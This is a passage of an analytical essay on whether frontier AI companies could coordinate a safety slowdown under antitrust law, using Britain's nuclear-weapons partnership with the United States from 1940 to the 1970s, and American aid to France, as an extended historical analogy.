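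Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state prosecutors, whom a friendly federal official cannot restrain.

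Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

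OpenAI's lobbyist could be right about the conversations and Felstead right about the pause, since their disagreement is partly about different activities. In 2014, the federal agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but says it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The department can also review a specific plan in advance, which would reassure the companies somewhat but would not bind the states. Companies that stopped at certain danger levels because a law required it would not be conspiring, so such a law would remove most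 of the problem.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere opposed the waiver, writing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Two days later, Ferguson voiced a similar suspicion for his own reasons, and there is no sign that Gomez persuaded him. Still, a trailing company may find it easier to obstruct the leaders by appealing to a regulator than to change their plans by building a better model. Antitrust law also limits what Cohere and its peers could do together. American courts have sometimes condemned joint refusals to deal with a competitor as illegal per se, so companies that boycotted the leader could end up in court.

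### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter described a way to end a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without bargaining over its pace. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

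OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is careful about safety, has compatible values and is close to building AGI first. This would be valuable to a leading company, which would lose a strong competitor and gain its researchers, and might accept conditions about safety in return. But OpenAI decides whether a project meets these criteria, and a company can easily conclude that a rival fails at least one. OpenAI has not announced that any project has met them, even though Anthropic was founded on safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects dangerous capabilities within a year. OpenAI has responded to Anthropic's progress by building stronger models and matching some of Anthropic's pledges.

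OpenAI would face little antitrust risk if it decided on its own to stop competing, but the Charter leaves the specifics of its promise to do so to "case-by-case agreements". If one of the two strongest AI companies agreed with the other to leave the market, the agreement would be very hard to defend without an act of Congress.

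## Does the leader value what the partner has built? Britain and the American bomb, 1940–1958

OpenAI has not acted on its promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it, but Britain did something similar in 1943. It gave up most of its own attempt to build an atomic bomb and sent its scientists to join the American one. In return it received written promises, including a veto over the weapon's use. Britain gave up the veto in 1948 and then built a bomb on its own. In 1958 it became the only country the United States would share weapon designs with. Over those years, Britain's technical ability and its value to Washington did not always rise and fall together.

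### A lead that lasted about a year

In March 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. The government asked a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

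That August, Churchill told his chiefs of staff he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement, as he recalled in a 1945 statement reprinted in Papers Past's *BRITAIN’S PART*. The chiefs recommended immediate action, and the project received the cover name Tube Alloys.

American work on the bomb was then smaller and slower than Britain's. Britain passed the MAUD findings to Washington, where they helped convince Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, that a bomb deserved a major effort. On October 11, 1941, President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply and offered only general cooperation. His advisers worried about secrecy in the United States, which was still neutral, and several wanted to build the plant in Britain.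 Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at that neighbour's mercy.

Within months the Americans had entered the war and begun to spend heavily, and they needed a partner much less. A year after the MAUD report, according to the historian Andrew Brown, Britain did not have the steel or the skilled men to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. In July 1942, less than ten months after Roosevelt's offer, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He recommended merging with the American project while Britain still had something to contribute.

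Britain's scientific knowledge became less valuable to the Americans partly because Britain had already shared it. The MAUD report proved how good the British scientists were, but anyone who read it needed them less. The work had also changed. A few physicists could show on paper that a bomb was possible, which was very valuable to a government still deciding whether to try, but once it had decided, it needed factories. Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar problem when a new model solves in hours a test that took months to build, though a milder one because the institute can build another test.

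Britain would probably have got better terms if it had accepted the American offer in 1941, but it might not have been able to enforce them. In June 1942, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share information without restriction but wrote nothing down, which allowed the Americans running the project "to be, or pretend to be, ignorant" of the policy (International Churchill Society, 2013). That December, scientists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and soon afterwards American officials cut back what they told the British.

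### Why Roosevelt signed at Quebec

The new American rule gave Britain only information it could use during the war. Since Britain was not building large plants, the rule excluded most of what it wanted. American officials also suspected that Britain's real aim was a head start in the post-war nuclear industry, partly because a manager from Imperial Chemical Industries ran Tube Alloys.

On February 16, 1943, Churchill complained in a telegram to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (State Department, 1943). He sent further messages on February 27 and March 20. In April the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, was still asking when Washington would answer, according to the State Department's *List of papers*.

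Churchill got further in person. On May 25, Cherwell told Bush in Washington that Britain wanted the information so that it could make its own weapons after the war. The next day, Churchill telegraphed Anderson that Roosevelt had nevertheless agreed to resume the exchange, on the understanding that the weapon would be ready for use in the current war (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

The two leaders signed an agreement in Quebec on August 19. It took effect that day, but the British government did not publish it until 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give information to third parties. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the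 work. Churchill also disclaimed any interest in the industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair.

The official reason for the agreement was that the bomb would come sooner if the two countries pooled "all available British and American brains and resources", according to the preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). This reason had some merit. Frisch, Peierls and several dozen colleagues went to the United States, and some worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos. Britain could also help to buy uranium, because British investors held a large stake in the Belgian company that mined it in the Congo and Belgium's government in exile was in London.

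But the Americans probably did not think they needed British scientists badly enough to grant Britain a veto in return. *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil* (2022) quotes one verdict that the British technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil", which few members of the British team would have accepted. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later called British help useful but not vital. He also wrote that without Britain's early and continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Both judgements may be right, since Britain made its most valuable contribution before it had negotiated what it would get in return.

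The promises also required little of Washington in 1943. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum R. Gordon Arneson wrote a decade later, quotes the terms on information. Full exchange applied to scientists "engaged in the same sections of the field". Information about large plants would depend on separate arrangements, which the committee had to approve. American officials had therefore kept much of their policy. Churchill's disclaimer addressed their suspicion of British commercial motives, and the veto on use could matter only if two close allies disagreed about a target in a war they were fighting together.

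Roosevelt was probably the decisive factor in 1943. He valued the partnership with Britain far more than the officials who ran the project did. In September 1944, he told Bush that he favoured complete exchange with Britain after the war. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that he seemed to want the weapon "used jointly or not at all". Bush was embarrassed, because Cherwell was in the room and Bush had never had a chance to advise the president privately. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush recalled that Roosevelt had done something very similar at the time of the first Quebec conference in 1943.

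The veto came up formally only once, on July 4, 1945, when Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Nothing suggests that Washington expected a refusal or would have changed its plans to avoid one. At the same meeting, the committee decided that while the war lasted, the United States would receive all the uranium the two countries bought together. The British members pointed out that this would leave Britain with no reserve, as recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

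### The promises after Roosevelt

Britain thought it had secured the post-war relationship too. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note saying that full collaboration on military and commercial uses of atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

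In November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain had decided to build large reactors to make plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb, and asked the United States for help. Clement Attlee, Britain's new prime minister, argued that Britain had earned the information by voluntarily giving up its own work during the war. He complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium, where they gained, but were much less willing to do so where Britain would gain.

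Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help Britain build a plutonium plant, and that he would not have understood it that way. American officials also objected on legal grounds that they might have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which would make it public while they were negotiating international control of atomic weapons there.

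Arneson's account gives a more practical reason for the Americans' reluctance. They doubted it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in Britain because it would be so exposed to attack in another war. In this respect, a more capable Britain was less attractive to them. By 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were discussing how to minimise "any disadvantage to the United States" from Britain having an atomic programme at all.

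Congress wrote the refusal into law with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It prohibited the transfer of secret atomic information to any foreign country, and anyone who broke it to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Hardly anyone in Congress knew the Quebec Agreement existed. Churchill later showed it to Senator McMahon, who told him there would have been no such act if the senators had seen it. McMahon may have been being polite, but his remark suggests that keeping the agreement secret left Britain with few defenders when it most needed them.

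Attlee's government set out to build a bomb on its own. According to an official who was present, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told ministers in October 1946 that Britain had to have a bomb so that no later foreign secretary would be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. He seems to have wanted the Americans to listen to Britain at least as much as he wanted the bomb itself.

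### Uranium in exchange for very little

Britain still had one thing that Washington badly wanted, uranium ore. Since July 1946, the two countries had split newly available ore equally. The American programme was running short, while ore piled up in Britain, which had no large reactor working yet. By late 1947 the British stockpile was about 3,200 tons. The American programme needed 2,547 tons for 1948, so the British stockpile could have supplied it for about fifteen months.

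The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* records that an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told two senators that the uranium shortage would have forced some of its operations to close without a new arrangement. Some members of Congress wanted to make European recovery money, the future Marshall Plan, conditional on uranium. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, argued against this at a meeting of the American side on November 24, 1947, saying that no British government could be expected to sell such an important asset for a sum that would do little to relieve its financial crisis.

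The State Department's record of that meeting, *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), also shows how little the Americans planned to give in return. Lovett's department agreed not to offer information in exchange for ore. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to promise even less, and one official objected that its draft gave the British no particular incentive to continue the talks. Commission staff had already asked British and Canadian scientists informally what they needed and considered their requests moderate.

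On January 7, 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement short of a treaty, so the Senate did not have to approve it. The United States would receive all the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. Britain would keep uranium for two reactors, the material in its production pipeline and a reserve of 660 tons, about a fifth of what it had held. The three governments would exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the detection of distant explosions and some kinds of reactor. They also cancelled most of their earlier agreements, which ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

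Two weeks later, Under Secretary of State Lovett told a congressional committee that raw materials had been "the heart of the negotiations" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). The State Department had particularly wanted to remove the veto, which he counted among the "embarrassing political provisions". He said of exchanging information, "We stand to learn more than we give."

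Britain had apparently given up scarce uranium for little in return. Lovett told the committee that the British had arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. They changed their minds after the Americans explained that nobody in the West could feel secure if a shortage held up the production of American bombs. The argument worked because it was partly true. Britain relied on those bombs for its own defence, so withholding the uranium would have hurt Britain too. Britain was also waiting for American economic aid. Lovett refused to make the aid conditional on uranium, but British ministers had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Congress that winter.

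Lovett had an obvious motive for presenting the deal to Congress as a triumph, and Britain did better than he implied. It kept enough uranium to run the reactors that would make plutonium for its first bomb, and cooperation on detecting foreign tests grew into a lasting intelligence partnership. The British ambassador expected more, predicting that the partnership would "develop and extend rapidly". But David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned at the signing that American law would still apply to each topic within the nine areas.

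The loss of the veto mattered in November 1950, when Truman told reporters that he was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea. Attlee flew to Washington, where Truman privately promised to consult Britain first. American officials kept that promise out of the communiqué, which recorded only that the president wished to keep the prime minister informed.

Britain did get a written say over the use of American bombers stationed there. In the early 1950s, the two governments agreed that using them in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", in the light of the circumstances at the time. According to *A matter of joint decision*, the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958 set out how the two sides would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces armed with American warheads. Britain's claim to be consulted about the bombers rested on the airfields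 it provided, so it would have had the same claim if it had never built a bomb.

### A British bomb and an unmoved Congress

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, briefly made Britain and the United States keener to combine their work. The Americans wanted most weapons made in the United States, with Britain contributing scientists and materials and receiving some finished bombs, but the British wanted to keep their own programme. The talks were still going on in February 1950, when the police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos in the British mission, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The talks then collapsed, and Britain now had to persuade the Americans that it was a useful partner even though one of its best scientists had been a spy.

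On October 3, 1952, Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia, seven years after the United States first exploded one. A writer in UK Defence Journal argues that the test proved Britain was willing to go it alone. It probably did, but the timing was unlucky. Twenty-nine days later, the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which gets much of its energy from joining light atoms together instead of splitting heavy ones. The explosion was equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 400 times the British bomb's yield of about 25,000 tons.

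Arneson's memorandum, apparently written in December 1953 for a summit in Bermuda, is good evidence of how little had changed. More than a year after the British test, the 1948 arrangement still governed the exchange of information. Arneson acknowledged that Washington had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked and gave the 1946 act as the reason. Around the same time the British ambassador told Douglas MacArthur, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, that London was satisfied with recent talks on atomic matters, though Cherwell would probably ask for more. (This MacArthur was a State Department official and the general's nephew.)

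Congress relaxed the law in 1954 to let the government tell allies about the size, weight, power and effects of American weapons, and Britain signed an agreement on these terms in June 1955. An air force needs this information to plan for carrying the bombs, but it does not explain how to make them. The change followed from American plans to fight a nuclear war in Europe alongside NATO and applied to other allies too, so it is weak evidence that Britain's 1952 test had impressed the Americans.

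### The autumn of 1957

By 1957 Britain was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb before a test ban, which the great powers were discussing, could come into force. The first tests, over the Pacific in May and June, were disappointing because the two thermonuclear devices yielded only about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons. A third bomb yielded about 0.7 megatons, but it was a very large atomic bomb, built partly in case the thermonuclear designs failed. The government let the public believe that Britain now had a hydrogen bomb.

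On October 4, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also be able to carry a warhead to an American city. Within a week, Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that Britain and the United States pool their efforts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–June 1957 | British tests yield between 0.2 and 0.7 megatons |
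| October 4, 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| October 25, 1957 | Eisenhower promises to ask Congress to change the law |
| November 8, 1957 | A British hydrogen bomb yields about 1.8 megatons |
| April 28, 1958 | Another British test yields about 3 megatons |
| July 2, 1958 | Eisenhower signs the amended law |
| July 3, 1958 | The two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement |
| August 4, 1958 | The agreement takes effect |

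On October 10, one of the two reactors at Windscale that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding country. Macmillan's diary shows that he limited what the public learned because he feared a full account would alarm Congress. He evidently thought the decision would depend on how competent the Americans believed Britain was.

Eisenhower hardly needed persuading. He had long regarded the McMahon Act as a mistake, and he wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis a year earlier, when he had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. The Americans also had practical reasons to help. They were arranging to base 60 Thor missiles in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union, and Britain might be more willing to support a test ban once it had designs that it did not need to test.

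At their meeting in Washington on October 24, Eisenhower told Macmillan that about four applications of atomic energy were too secret to share unless the Soviets already knew about them. He thought they knew about two. Soviet progress had weakened the case for secrecy, since withholding a design from Britain made little sense if doing so no longer kept it from the Soviets.

### "Substantial progress" becomes a legal test

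In their declaration of October 25, Eisenhower and Macmillan promised a change in the law so that scientists from Britain, the United States and "other friendly countries" could work together. Members of Congress were worried about the other friendly countries because they did not want to help create new nuclear powers. Several of these countries might start weapons programmes, and France was already working on one.

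They solved this by setting different conditions for different kinds of help. Many allies could receive information for training and planning, along with some non-nuclear parts of weapons. But the United States could share information about how to design and manufacture the bombs only with a country that had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The president also had to find that sharing would serve American security without unreasonable risk, and that the ally was contributing substantially to the common defence.

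The congressional committee on atomic energy said that a country had made substantial progress only if it could make a variety of weapons by itself and had already built and staffed its own weapons laboratories, factories and testing station. Theoretical knowledge or a few test explosions would not be enough. Britain would not have met this standard in October 1952, but by 1958 it had a weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, several plutonium reactors, test sites in Australia and the Pacific, and atomic bombs in service with the Royal Air Force. No other American ally was close to meeting the standard.

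For years, each improvement in Britain's weapons had brought it hardly anything from Washington. Once it met the legal threshold, it suddenly qualified for designs that would have taken it many more years and tests to develop. The bargaining theory discussed earlier predicts a similar jump when a weak alternative becomes better than the deal on offer, but here Congress had set the threshold by statute. Britain could not have aimed for it when it decided to build a bomb, because the rule did not exist until the programme was more than ten years old.

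The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amended law. The agreement allowed them to exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy an American submarine reactor.

The wording of the law may also make capability look more influential than it was. Congress knew it was legislating for Britain, and might have chosen the test because Britain would pass it and France would not. In that case, Britain's weapons gave the Americans a convenient way to limit their help to one ally, but were not the reason they wanted to help.

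### British tests or Soviet success

Historians have explained the agreement in two main ways. In one account, Britain earned it through its hydrogen bomb tests, which convinced the Americans that Britain would go ahead whatever they did, that withholding information only wasted allied money, and that British scientists might have something to teach them. In the other, Sputnik frightened Washington into valuing allies it had taken for granted, and Britain was well placed to benefit.

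The order of events is a problem for the simplest version of the first account. Eisenhower made his promise three weeks after Sputnik and two weeks before Britain's first successful megaton test in November, so that test cannot have caused the promise. The tests in May and June came early enough, but their effect depends on what the Americans thought had happened. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in "Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff" (1992) that Britain had exaggerated its achievement. John Baylis, a historian of British nuclear strategy, replied that the disappointing devices really were thermonuclear. If American scientists analysed the fallout, they may have known more than the British public about Britain's progress. They could have inferred even from a low yield that Britain was close to success.

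The later tests could still have influenced Congress, which did not pass the amendment until the following summer. By then Britain had exploded two bombs of more than a megaton. A sceptical senator would have found it much harder to argue that Britain had not made substantial progress, or that American help would turn it into a nuclear power.

The second account explains the timing better. Britain had possessed a bomb for five years without getting American designs, then received a presidential promise within three weeks of Sputnik. But fear of the Soviet Union does not explain why only Britain got the designs. In December 1957, the United States offered its NATO allies missiles with warheads under American control, and it could have offered Britain only that. Soviet success seems to have made Washington want to share designs, and British capability seems to have helped Britain get them.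 The evidence that capability helped is weaker, because Britain also had an old wartime partnership with the United States, a president who liked Britain, and airfields the Americans were using. France had no bomb in 1958, so comparing the two countries that year cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of trust.

Baylis gives much of the credit to people, especially Eisenhower, Macmillan and a loose group of scientists, officers and intelligence officials on both sides who had wanted cooperation for years. This resembles Keohane's argument that weak allies gain influence through friends inside the American government. But Britain had such friends well before 1957, and some had quietly helped it all along without being able to change the law. They were probably most useful after Sputnik gave them an opportunity, because they already knew what to ask for.

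Perhaps the clearest sign of what the Americans thought of British weapons came after they had signed the agreement to share their own designs. At a technical meeting in September 1958, British scientists described their latest work, including a method of "boosting" an atomic bomb with a small amount of thermonuclear fuel. According to a British officer involved in the exchanges, the American delegation was surprised by how much the British knew and called a recess. If he was right, the Americans were still underestimating British knowledge when they agreed to share their designs.

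## Does capability bring a say in decisions or only access? Britain and France after 1958

Once Britain could see American weapon designs, it largely stopped using its own. The hydrogen bomb that the Royal Air Force received from 1961 used a British-made version of an American warhead. France built its bomb alone. For the next 15 years the two countries owned the same kind of weapon but had very different relations with Washington, so comparing them is a fair way to see what an ally gains from such a weapon.

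### Depending on an American missile

Britain had been developing a missile called Blue Streak to carry its warheads. It would have stood at fixed sites on a small, crowded island, and the government cancelled it in April 1960, after spending about £60 million by Macmillan's later count. Britain planned to buy Skybolt instead, an American missile that a bomber could release far from its target. Eisenhower wanted a base for American missile submarines in return, and Britain let the United States use Holy Loch in Scotland.

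The United States promised Britain at least 100 Skybolt missiles, and the British built many of their defence plans around them, according to Time's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt*. Britain still made its own warheads but no longer had its own long-range missile. Macmillan later told President Kennedy that he had made an error of judgement and should have kept the British missile.

### A force the leader would rather not have

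In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, treated small allied nuclear forces as a danger to the United States. If nuclear war came, he wanted to attack the enemy's forces and spare its cities. The Soviet Union would then have a reason to spare Western cities too, because the Americans would still hold enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet ones. This could work only if one authority chose all the targets, because an ally that fired at Moscow independently would remove the Soviet reason for restraint.

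McNamara (1962), in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, also argued that a small force aimed at cities might tempt the Soviet Union to destroy it first. Using it against cities would be suicide for its owner, and using it against military targets would achieve next to nothing. He added that each new force encouraged other countries to want their own. He therefore called limited forces operating independently "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent".

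A few days later McNamara said he had not meant Britain, which planned its bombers' targets jointly with the Americans. That left France as the country he meant. But his argument applied to any government that could take back its force and use it alone, and Britain insisted on its right to do so.

In the earlier bargaining examples, a partner's capability either benefited the leader or made no difference to it. McNamara gave it a negative value. Suppose the leader rates the added danger from an ally's independent force at 10, or at 2 if the two plan their targets together. It would then offer concessions worth up to 8 for joint planning. An ally can therefore gain something from a capability the leader doesn't want, but only by giving up control that it may have built the weapon to keep. The leader might also find it easier to obstruct the force than to make concessions.

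Many people in Britain suspected obstruction when McNamara cancelled Skybolt that winter. The American government gave technical and financial reasons, while *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, gives more weight to the administration's new military policy and its disarmament efforts. At a White House meeting on December 10, McNamara proposed offering Britain three alternatives, one of which was to pay the remaining development cost and buy the missile anyway (White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962)). This is some evidence against a plot, since an administration set on disarming Britain would hardly have suggested it.

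### Three days at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from December 18 to 21. Kennedy immediately improved the offer by proposing that the United States pay half of the roughly $200 million needed to finish Skybolt. Britain would then benefit from more than $400 million of American work for about $100 million. McNamara weakened the offer by estimating, in front of the British, that only 20–30% of the missiles would work. Kennedy also offered an older missile, Hound Dog, but it would have left British bombers with 18 inches of clearance at take-off.

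Macmillan wanted Polaris, the missile that American submarines carried. Kennedy was reluctant because Polaris would last much longer than Skybolt and because France, and later Germany, might ask for it too. In the State Department's record of December 19, Kennedy proposes a joint study that would reach a judgement during the winter.

Macmillan replied that if Britain could not stay in the nuclear club he would resign, and the Americans would then face a series of leaders like Hugh Gaitskell, whose Labour Party opposed an independent British force. He said Britain could build its own missile-carrying submarines in about six years, though this would mean higher taxes and a deep rift with the United States. But he also promised not to do anything petty and said the Americans could keep their base at Holy Loch, which was probably the most useful thing Britain could have withheld.

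The next day he admitted that seven or eight British units would add so little to a Western arsenal already able to blow up the world that "the whole thing is ridiculous". He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with the Joneses. He also wanted other countries to go on valuing Britain's advice, according to the State Department's record of December 20, and he gave the Soviet rocket threats during the Suez crisis as an example of what Britain might have to face alone. Kennedy answered that American policy had always been to discredit national deterrents and that he could not start saying the opposite.

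Kennedy and Macmillan settled this with wording that each could interpret in his own way. The United States would sell Britain Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the warheads and the submarines. Under the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (The American Presidency Project), the force would serve the Western alliance except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". Both governments also promised to do their best to create a multilateral NATO nuclear force, in which several countries would pool their weapons.

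Britain kept its own nuclear force, though some Conservative members of parliament had worried that the small print of the Nassau agreement would eventually leave it with none (Time's *The Allies After Nassau*). By November 1963 the government was telling its allies that it had met its specific obligation by assigning its bombers to NATO and pledging the submarines (Hansard's *Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force*). President Johnson stopped pressing for the multilateral force a year later, and nobody built it.

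### What moved Kennedy

In March 1963 Kennedy asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to investigate how the United States and Britain had fallen into a crisis over the Skybolt missile. His report stayed secret for three decades before appearing as a book, Neustadt (1999). It traces the crisis to a massive misunderstanding, in which Macmillan had assumed that Washington would finish Skybolt and sell it to him. The misunderstanding explains the quarrel better than it explains the settlement, since Kennedy could have apologised without providing Polaris missiles.

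Kennedy does not seem to have agreed to supply Polaris for the military value of a British nuclear force. His government thought small independent forces were harmful, and Macmillan conceded that Britain's would add almost nothing. Macmillan's threat to go it alone was also weak, because Britain would have waited six years for worse submarines, at great expense, and lost American goodwill.

Concern for Macmillan's government is a better explanation for the Polaris sale. Even before the meeting, officials in Washington thought the British uproar was "really political rather than military", according to a report in Papers Past. Kennedy told Macmillan that he had not realised how strongly Britain would react. The New York Review of Books later described Polaris as help for Macmillan on the eve of an election. This overstates the urgency, since the election was almost two years away and Macmillan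 resigned before it, though a government can fall without an election. Peter Hennessy, a historian of British government, writes in a British Academy article that much of the advice Kennedy received was against the sale, and he calls the result an amazing personal achievement. He describes Macmillan talking about the Somme until almost everyone in the room had tears in their eyes.

The bomb still mattered because it determined what Macmillan could ask for. Italy also had weak governments, but Kennedy did not offer them Polaris to help them survive. Britain had warheads for the missiles, a law that allowed the exchange of designs, and a broken American promise. When Kennedy asked why he shouldn't help France too, Macmillan replied that the British had made a contract which had not worked out. Kennedy was also anxious to answer the charge of bad faith. The bomb gave Britain a claim to American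 help, and Kennedy probably honoured it so generously because he was worried about Macmillan and the alliance.

Britain had a say in this decision, in the strict sense used here. On Wednesday Kennedy wanted to spend the winter studying the question, and by Friday he had agreed to the sale, which he very probably would not have done without Macmillan. But Britain influenced only what it could buy, and American strategy did not change.

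### The same offer to France

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara on February 13, 1960. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* says that American intelligence had predicted the place but not the date. Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear technology with France, but the law prevented it and his officials were divided. Kennedy's government was more firmly opposed. Kennedy told Macmillan that helping France would not change President de Gaulle at all, would increase pressure for a German bomb, and would lead every later nuclear power to expect the same help.

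After Nassau, however, Kennedy offered de Gaulle Polaris on similar terms. The offer was far less useful to France, which had neither a submarine to carry the missiles nor a warhead that would fit them. Accepting would also have meant pledging the force to NATO. De Gaulle refused at a press conference on January 14, 1963, where he also announced that he would keep Britain out of the Common Market. Macmillan had assured Kennedy that a missile deal would have "absolutely none" of the feared effect on Britain's negotiations to join. He may have been right that de Gaulle's real motives lay in other concerns, including farming and a long-standing doubt about Britain's attachment to Europe, but Nassau gave de Gaulle a convenient example of Britain's attachment to the United States instead.

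The United States formally banned help for French nuclear weapons and missiles in April 1964. Two years later de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command, though it stayed in the alliance. By the end of the decade France had its own weapons laboratories, factories, test sites, bombers and hydrogen bomb. Congress had required much the same things of Britain in 1958, but France had so far received nothing from the Americans for having them.

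### Nixon's different valuation

President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger secretly reversed the policy because they thought a better French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. The change became public only in 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection", based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. Ullman's sources dated the change to 1973. Papers declassified since then date Nixon's decision to February 1970, after a visit by de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

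French engineers had asked for help with missile reliability, navigation by the stars, and the re-entry vehicles that protect a warhead on its way down. In 1971 Nixon approved "minimal aid", enough to improve the existing missiles but not to develop new ones. The Pentagon refused to share star navigation because it might make French missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet ones.

In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for more, including help with the trigger of a new warhead. American law restricted the transfer of weapon designs, so the two sides discussed "negative guidance", in which French scientists would describe their work and the Americans would tell them if it was wrong. Ullman believed that this had happened. The papers confirm that Galley asked for it, but do not show when, or on whose authority, the Americans supplied it.

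The French had not earned this help through the quality of their program. John Foster, the Pentagon official who knew their missiles best, called it the "worst nuclear program in the world". The weapon that McNamara had considered a danger in 1962 now seemed useful because different officials were judging it. Kissinger also wanted to use the help to manage France. He hoped to encourage French rivalry with Britain so that Europe would not unite against the United States, and he planned to make Galley "drool" while giving him very little. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when France and the United States quarrelled about the Middle East, an American officer told Galley that French policy was removing the basis for the understandings. Galley's new requests made no progress for at least a year.

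American help therefore gave Washington some influence over France. French influence over Washington is harder to find. Kissinger said he wanted the general orientation of French policy in return, and no document in the collection records him changing an American policy to suit Paris.

In June 1974 NATO's members declared in Ottawa that the British and French forces could play "a deterrent role of their own" and strengthened the alliance as a whole. This was a considerable change from the US position at Ann Arbor twelve years earlier, but it did not commit Washington to anything. When Ullman's article appeared, France confirmed the American help but insisted that its deterrent remained totally independent (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989)). By the mid-1970s, the two forces were as follows:

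| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | British-made, drawing on American designs | French designs |
| Missiles | American Polaris | French, improved with American advice |
| Test site | Nevada | French Polynesia |
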